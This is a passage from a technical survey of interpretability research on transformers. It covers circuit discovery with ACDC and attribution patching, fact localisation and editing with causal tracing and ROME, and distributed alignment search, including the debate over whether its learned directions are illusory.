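With a score such as the logit difference, ACDC tends to discard components that work against the right answer, because removing them improves the score. It missed the negative name movers for this reason, and even with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds. The replacement values also affect the results. On a small transformer built to reverse a list, the AUC was 0.2 with values from source inputs and 1.0 with zeros.

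Pruning edges in sequence only partly solves the problem of redundancy. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the second still works, and then keeps the second. It therefore finds one of the two, depending on the order of testing, whereas testing each edge separately in the intact model would find neither.

### Estimating every edge at once

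ACDC needs a new run of the model for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from calculus, called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v,

change in the score ≈ (z_u on the source − z_u on the base) · (gradient of the score with respect to v's input, on the base).

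The first factor is the change in what u writes, and the second is how strongly the score responds to small changes in what v reads. Running the model once on each input gives the first factor for every u, and one backward pass gives the second for every v. Two forward passes and one backward pass can therefore score all 32,491 edges on a pair of inputs, while patching each edge separately would take more than 32,000 forward passes.

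EAP's estimates are rough. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Yet EAP recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues found this surprising and noted that the known circuits are themselves imperfect. On the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on what remained did better than EAP alone.

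EAP fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose an edge carries 3 on the base input and 0 on the source input, and the score is the smaller of the edge's value and 1. Patching the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the score is flat at 3, so the gradient is zero and EAP estimates a change of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. KL divergence can't be used as the score for the same reason. On the base input, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero.

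Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over points between the two inputs. In the example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 3, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, the true effect. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), only the first has a slope of 1, so the estimate is −0.6, which is too small in magnitude but no longer zero.

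Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two inputs rather than the values on each edge:

score(u→v) = (z_u′ − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), with k from 1 to m

Here L is the score with its sign reversed, e and e′ are the embeddings of the base and source inputs, and z_u and z_u′ are u's outputs on them. Because the rest of the network changes along with the edge, the sum no longer equals the true effect of patching that edge, even with many steps. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which makes EAP-IG take about five times as long as EAP, though it is still far faster than patching.

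They compared the methods by faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and more so on many tasks, although circuits from actual patching were sometimes more faithful than either. They also found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still be unfaithful, so measuring overlap can't replace testing faithfulness. EAP-IG became a standard method, but Li and Subramani found that its circuits differ substantially from those of another gradient-style method on the same task.

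### Graphs from a single run

All these searches need a source input that changes the relevant fact and little else, and many ordinary texts have no obvious counterpart of this kind. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) build a graph for one prediction from one ordinary run. The stream at each position is a sum, so they ask how close each term comes to the whole. For a term z in a sum y, the importance before normalisation is

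max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. They start at the last position, keep the terms with a large enough share, and repeat the calculation for whatever produced those terms.

This makes it possible to study any prompt with very little compute. But a component can change the result and still get an importance of zero. If two components write (5, 3) and (−1, −1), their sum is (4, 2). The first has an importance of 6 − 2 = 4, and the second has max(0, 6 − 8) = 0. A component that works against the answer, such as a negative name mover, can therefore be missing from the graph. Chen and colleagues add that the resulting scores for input tokens are the same whichever output token a researcher wants to explain. As with direct logit attribution, a large term need not have a large causal effect.

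Chen and colleagues' own graph, which divides a chosen token's logit into positive and negative shares, avoids the first two problems. It also labels each step into a head as query, key or value. On 100 prompts of the Mary and John type, the researchers started from the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit and ranked the earlier heads that feed them. S-inhibition heads were always among the inputs to the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1, and previous token heads were among the inputs to the induction heads' keys 98% of the time, with a median rank of 3. In models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the graph's connection strengths also predicted how much damage ablation would do, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers.

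However, the rankings left out the heads in the first layer, which include two of the three duplicate token heads. Since first-layer components get large shares whatever the task, Chen and colleagues also compared the graphs with ones from matched sentences with three different names. In the third to seventh layers, heads in the known circuit appeared among the inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often for the three-name sentences, while other components lost at most 19 points. Producing a graph takes only one run, but deciding which parts of it belong to the task took a second, carefully chosen input.

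## 2022 to 2023: where facts are stored, and whether the location helps to edit them

The search for circuits concentrated on attention heads, but MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters. Many researchers suspected that MLPs store facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. If so, they should be able to find where a fact is stored and rewrite it there. They did learn to rewrite facts, but knowing the location helped much less than they expected.

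### MLPs as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described the MLP as a kind of lookup table. Leaving out constants, its output is

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here neuron i's input weights are its key kᵢ, and its output vector is its value vᵢ. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads.)

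The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", and in upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. The researchers then multiplied each neuron's value vector by the unembedding matrix. In the upper layers, the highest-scoring token matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest example for only up to 3.5% of neurons, though this is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

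The lookup table doesn't seem to have one entry per fact. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron. Researchers still use the key-value view. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the values as feature vectors.

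### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, using prompts like "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. Let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when a neuron's activation is w, and w̄ its normal activation. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients:

score = w̄ ∫ P′(αw̄) dα = P(w̄) − P(0), with α from 0 to 1

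The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score estimates how much the probability would fall if a researcher set this one neuron to zero.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across different wordings of a fact. These averaged 4.13 per fact and were mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The drop is partly expected, because it overlaps with the criterion used to choose the neurons. Editing was less successful. When the researchers replaced the old answer with a new one in these neurons' output vectors, the new answer became the model's top prediction only 34.4% of the time.

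The same search also finds neurons for grammar. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found one neuron in BERT shared by "this" and "that", and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but had little effect on which word BERT ranked higher. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. It seems safer to conclude only that the search, because it examines neurons at the blank itself, can pick up any neuron that makes the right word more likely, whether or not that neuron stores a fact.

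### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead looked for the point in the computation where the model recalls the fact. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a noisy base input:

1. Run the source input, "The Space Needle is in downtown", and save every activation.
2. Run the base input, which is the same text with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.
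3. Run the base input again, but restore one saved activation at one token and layer.

Meng and colleagues calculated the total effect as the probability of "Seattle" in step 1 minus its probability in step 2, and the indirect effect as its probability in step 3 minus its probability in step 2. Repeating step 3 for every token and layer gives a map of the indirect effects.

Across 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Recovery peaked again in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

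A restored stream may only be carrying information that earlier layers computed. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the test while freezing the MLPs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention made no such difference. So the answer seems to depend on how the middle MLPs process the subject's name. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

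Zhang and Nanda's comparison showed that the size of the peak depends partly on the metric. The pattern also varies between model families. In models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at this token, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025).

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis with an editing method called ROME, for rank-one model editing. It treats the MLP's second matrix W as a memory. A key k is now the whole list of neuron activations that a subject produces at its last token, and its value is the MLP's output, Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value:

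- k* is the average list of activations for "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts.
- v* is an MLP output, found by gradient descent, that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".

It then makes the smallest change, in a least-squares sense, to what W returns for other keys:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

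The matrix C = KKᵀ, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which neurons tend to be active together. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals the intended value, v*. The values for other keys change in proportion to those keys' overlap with k*. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k* is (1, 0), the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. An edit to one subject can therefore also affect similar subjects.

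The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test editing. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new answer to the true one. The third shows how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
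| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME also worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

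However, ROME edits something narrower than a belief. Meng and colleagues note that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Niu and colleagues found that edits also often fail to carry over to synonyms, so a model edited on "toothache" may not give the same answer for "tooth pain".

### Attention knockout and three steps of recall

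Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but not when information moves to the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this by blocking attention between chosen positions. They set the match score for a connection to minus infinity before the softmax in every head of a layer, which makes the connection's weight zero. If the last position attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The intervention therefore removes information from the blocked token and also slightly increases the weights on the others.

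Information blocked in one layer could still cross in a neighbouring one, so the researchers blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Their experiments support a three-step account.

1. **Early MLPs add information about the subject at its last token.** The researchers projected the stream there onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In later layers, nearly half did. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.
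2. **The relation reaches the last position.** Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the next one.
3. **Attention extracts the answer from the subject.** Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's output had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs.

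The third step does more than copy. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's stream, but first in the attention output. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, a head's OV matrix also linked the subject's tokens directly to the answer. Some factual associations therefore seem to be stored in attention weights as well as MLPs. The evidence for the first and third steps depends on projecting intermediate activations onto the vocabulary, which is only an approximation, particularly in early layers.

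### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared causal tracing with editing using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. They edited each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, separately at nine layers. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability causal tracing restored, and how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability ROME achieved. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

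It didn't. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict edit success:

| Predictors | Share of variance explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6 |
| Choice of layer alone | 94.7 |
| Both | 94.8 |

The 94.7% needs careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for paraphrases and similar subjects, on another dataset and in GPT-2 XL.

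Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on tasks that might match tracing better, such as erasing or strengthening a known fact. Tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance than the choice of layer alone. They helped most when the model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly what causal tracing does. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

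One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose an MLP at layer 15 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer while leaving the layer 15 weights intact. ROME is well suited to this because it searches for a v* that produces the new answer, given the rest of the network. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can influence the answer, but doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

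Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where activations carry information about the fact, which may not be where changing the weights would work best. If so, the tracing results can be correct even though they don't help with editing. But a successful edit then can't confirm them, which undermines an argument that many earlier papers had used.

There is still a case for localisation. Tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Experiments that freeze and zero the MLPs at that token also support their role, and this evidence doesn't depend on editing. The results undermine only the further inference from a fact's tracing map to the best layer for editing that fact.

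### Neurons for relations

Liu, Chen and colleagues later tested whether models have neurons for a relation, such as "is the CEO of", rather than for single facts. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 12 relations in two Llama 2 models. For each relation, they selected the 3,000 neurons whose activations best distinguished its prompts from other prompts. They counted every output of the MLP's three matrices as a neuron, which gives 835,584 in the smaller model. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy for most relations, even on new subjects, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

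However, accuracy almost never fell to zero, and some relations shared neurons. The sets for "mother" and "father" had 2,053 neurons in common. Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another.

In 2026, *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* questioned the method's assumptions. The number of relevant neurons varied between relations, so a fixed 3,000 can't suit them all, and the choice of internal signal affected which neurons the search found. The overlap between relations remained even when shared subjects couldn't explain it. Some of the categories also matched the model's own organisation poorly. The search found no strong set of neurons for the relation between products and companies, but ablation had a much clearer effect when the researchers narrowed the relation to cars and their makers. When a search fails to locate a concept, the researcher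 may have defined the concept's boundaries wrongly.

### Planting the answer in advance

Researchers can't check a localisation method directly in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows the true location. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, built small transformers in which the location was known. Each had 16 attention heads and learned to classify sequences using tokens at three positions. Asiaee then moved the informative tokens to three other positions and fine-tuned only three chosen heads. The test was to find those heads by patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the original one, on the same input.

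The table gives the average overlap between the selected and planted heads over five runs. The score is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If three heads are planted and a method selects two of them plus one other, it scores 0.5. The decoys in the last column are copies of the planted heads, and Asiaee scaled the copies' outputs down to 5%.

| Method | Only planted heads changed | Noise in other heads | Three decoy heads |
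|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, adding the best head each time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Largest change in activation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Random choice | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Patching recovered most of the planted heads and was much less affected by decoys. But in the simplest setting it did worse than picking the heads whose activations had changed most. Patching heads separately did worse still, with a score of 0.60, which corresponds to finding all three heads in one run and two in each of the other four. Searching every set of three heads scored the same as adding heads one at a time, so a better search would not have helped. The set that restored the most performance was sometimes not the planted one, probably in part because fine-tuning also changed the heads' output matrices, which come after the point where Asiaee patched.

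Asiaee also fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open language model, on three question-answering datasets. Patching the five highest-ranked of 408 heads and MLPs recovered 93% of the improvement in the likelihood of the reference answer on general-knowledge questions and all of it on biomedical ones, but only 34% on mathematics problems. Learning to stop after the answer accounted for 89% of the improvement on the general-knowledge questions and about 62% on the biomedical ones. The fine-tuned model still did no better than chance on the general-knowledge questions, and it answered "yes" to nearly every biomedical one. So the five components mainly encode the answer format and when to stop, rather than new knowledge.

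The locations did not clearly help with training either. Asiaee trained small sets of additional weights in layers chosen by patching, and compared them with equally large sets in random layers. The layers chosen by patching did slightly better on two datasets, by less than the variation between runs, and worse on mathematics. The comparison may understate how much patching can help, because Asiaee chose layers by their attention heads even though MLPs were often among the most important components.

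## 2023 to 2024: searching for the subspace that carries a variable

A variable encoded as a direction often shares its neurons with other variables, so patching whole heads, layers or neurons can miss it. In 2023 the Stanford group that had introduced interchange interventions began using gradient descent to learn these directions. The new method found algorithms that swapping neurons had missed, but it also started a dispute over whether some of the learned directions affect the model's computation when nothing is patched.

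### A network whose neurons mix two variables

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the input rotated by 20 degrees:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1).

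Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stands for x₁. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping x₁ should change the answer to "true". But swapping h₁ gives it the source value of 0.60, while h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The sum is 1.54, which is too low, so the answer stays "false". The guess fails even though the network does compute "x₁ and x₂". If the researcher first rotates the two neurons back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂, and swapping the first one gives "true".

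### Rotate, swap, rotate back

A distributed interchange intervention follows the same recipe for any activation:

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

Here h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source inputs, and R is a rotation. P₁ keeps the rotated coordinates that stand for the variable and sets the others to zero, while P₀ does the opposite.

For example, let the base activation be (3, 1) and the source activation (1, 5), and suppose the concept lies along the diagonal. The coordinate along the diagonal is the sum of the two numbers divided by √2, so it is 4/√2 for the base and 6/√2 for the source. The other coordinate is the first number minus the second, divided by √2, which is 2/√2 for the base. Replacing the base's diagonal coordinate with the source's and rotating back gives (4, 2). These numbers add up to 6, as in the source, and still differ by 2, as in the base.

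Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. It minimises

loss = Σ CE( N(base, with the subspace from source), H(base, with X from source) )

over many pairs of inputs, where CE is the cross-entropy between the network's output probabilities after the swap and the answer that the high-level model H predicts after a swap of its variable X. Training changes only R, and the network N stays fixed. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the token position and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

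### The equality task

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. They trained small three-layer networks, with a random vector for each object, and compared three high-level models. The table gives the best IIA they found for each, where chance is about 50%.

| Variables in the high-level model | DAS (%) | Best alignment with whole neurons (%) |
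|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100 | 73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99 | 64 |
| Which object comes first | 55 | 54 |

The 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) came from a layer with 16 neurons, using eight rotated coordinates for each pair. With one coordinate for each pair, the IIA was 88%. Both figures may be somewhat too high because Geiger and colleagues reported the best of three runs and measured IIA on the examples that had trained the rotation.

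To check that the subspace for "the first pair matches" didn't just store both objects, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside it to look for the identity of the first object. The IIA was 51%, so the subspace seems to hold the relation. The same check gave a different result in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. DAS had found a subspace in this model for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation inside that subspace found the identity of one of the words with an IIA of up to 98%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that this subspace held the two words rather than the relation between them.

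They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which answer at chance. It could not raise the IIA in small ones. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, though, it found directions that changed the output as the high-level model predicted. A rotation of a large layer has so many adjustable numbers that a good score alone is weak evidence. (Non-linear alignment maps later made this problem much worse.)

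### Boundless DAS and the price task

Trying every possible number of coordinates is impractical in a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the number learnable. Their method, Boundless DAS, gives each variable the rotated coordinates between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂, and swaps coordinate k by a fraction

mₖ = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With boundaries at 0 and 10 and β = 1, coordinate 9 gets 73% of its source value and coordinate 11 gets 27%. With β = 0.1, the shares are almost exactly 100% and 0%. Training lowers β gradually, so the boundaries can move early on and become sharp by the end.

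Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item "costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars", for example, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Four high-level models solve the task perfectly:

| Variable or variables | Highest IIA (%) | IIA with a random rotation (%) |
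|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 90 | about 50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 86 | about 50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 70 | about 60 |
| The range itself | 72 | about 60 |

The two models that compare the price with a bound fit far better than the others. They are compatible, because the first leaves one comparison inside the final step. The comparisons appeared around layer 10, just after the price, and later at the last token. Each needed only 5 to 10% of the dimensions.

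The controls make this result more convincing than the IIA scores alone. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on the range from $2.51 to $5.51, where the IIA was 95%. It was 83% both when they put unrelated text before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On an untrained LLaMA model, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% that comes from always giving the more common answer. It could also find a subspace that moved probability to the words "dog" and "give". But the IIA of these alignments dropped to 0% in every robustness test.

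### How a patch can switch on an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that a subspace swap can change the output in the intended way without changing anything the model normally uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first encodes the concept (1 or −1), but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on every normal input, but changing it would change the output. They call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

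Patching either coordinate alone does not change the output. Patching along the diagonal, with base (1, 0) and source (−1, 0), changes the diagonal coordinate from 1/√2 to −1/√2 and leaves the perpendicular coordinate at 1/√2, so the result is (0, −1). This patch writes half of the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction into the dormant direction. The output changes, but (0, −1) is an off-distribution activation, and the new route from concept to output exists only because of the patch.

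MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal to the name movers that encodes which name comes first in the Mary and John sentence. They trained DAS to find one direction in an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and another in the residual stream at about the same depth. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows how much patching between the two name orders reduced the logit difference, and how often it made the model predict the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

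| Patched | MLP: reduction (%) | MLP: wrong name (%) | Stream: reduction (%) | Stream: wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction from DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its connected part | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Its disconnected part | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. The direction in the stream keeps its effect when its disconnected part is removed. For the stream, "connected" means that the name movers' queries can read it, since later components together can read every direction there. The S-inhibition heads also write to the direction in the stream, as the known circuit would predict.

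When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the original MLP. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that DAS had found something the MLP learned.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Intervening along one direction in an MLP's activations could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 is nearly equivalent to an intervention of this kind. Without the disconnected part, that intervention's success at producing the new answer fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. A ROME edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway through an MLP that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing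 didn't predict where edits succeed.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test for one would also reject good directions. In an example they take from Makelov and colleagues, a network copies a number x. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the third neuron carries x. But that neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 in the base input and x = 5 in the source input, patching the third neuron gives 5, while Wu and colleagues get only 1.8 from patching the connected part.

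However, the 1.8 depends on the choice of scale. The connected part has a length of about 0.45, while Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length one. With that scaling, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes the test. The illusory direction, halfway between the first two neurons, also passes, because only one direction can affect a single output number and swapping it always swaps the output. The example therefore shows that the test can miss bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

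Wu and colleagues' more general point still holds. Nothing prevents a network's activations from having components in directions that don't affect the next layer, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. Finding such a part is a reason to suspect a direction, but it doesn't prove that the direction is unfaithful.

They also dispute the evidence. Patching the MLP's direction produced the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, so they would have reported that DAS found nothing there. Their own run gave an IIA of 4% for the MLP and 70% for the stream, which agrees with Makelov and colleagues' numbers. The two groups disagree about how to measure the effect. Roughly halving the logit difference can be trivial if the model was nearly undecided, for example when the right name's probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share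 a task, so a component matters if patching it removes half of a large logit difference, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues say that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

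Both sides make concessions. Makelov and colleagues admit that the true mechanism has no settled definition, and that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They also admit that rotating their toy network turns the illusory direction into the faithful one, so their argument assumes that heads and MLPs are the right units of explanation. They accept that DAS can find faithful directions, and recommend using it on the residual stream and checking the results with other methods. Wu and colleagues agree that MLPs between two communicating components will often contain such directions, and welcome measures other than IIA. But they regard the directions as facts about the network's geometry, while Makelov and colleagues regard them as a false explanation of its behaviour. For someone who wants to know how the model normally reaches its answer, the result with random weights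 seems to favour Makelov and colleagues.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

A subspace can also be faithful but too broad. If swapping the "continent" of Paris for that of Tokyo also makes Parisians speak Japanese, the subspace carries more than the continent. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to measure this, with five kinds of entity, such as cities and verbs, and at least four attributes for each. It uses two scores:

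- Cause is how often a swap changes the target attribute to the source's value. After a swap from "Tokyo is a large city", the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" should give "Asia".
- Iso is how often the other attributes stay the same. After the same swap, "People in Paris speak" should still give "French".

The final score is the average of the two. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version whose loss also penalises changes to the other attributes:

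loss = loss for Cause + average loss for Iso over the other attributes

The table gives scores for Llama 2 7B, on entities and on prompt wordings that were not in the training data.

| Method | New entities (%) | New wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe trained to erase the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned choice of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
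| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS scored higher than selecting neurons, which supports the view that attributes are spread over many neurons. But the best scores are modest. If a model answers every prompt correctly, an intervention that does nothing gets an Iso of 100% and a Cause near zero, which average about 50%.

Some of the shortfall may come from the model. No method could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, and all five methods that used labels had difficulty with the same pairs. Language and continent were separable, however. Separation also improved with depth, with Iso for the "country" subspace rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

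### Months as numbers

By 2026 researchers were using DAS as one step in longer investigations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as points on a circle at the token for the month, so it might find the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

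They trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. In all four tasks, the model combined the inputs in the same place, the MLP in layer 18 at the last token. Just before this MLP, DAS could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and a subspace for the answer appeared. Yet probes found no reliable circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25.

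This shows where the model combines the inputs, but not how. To find out, Feucht and colleagues patched between tasks within the subspaces that DAS had found. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. Patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14 or 114, and never a month. Over 60% of the patches in this second direction gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high as correct. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, though both correspond to September. So it seems to add first and then convert the sum to a month.

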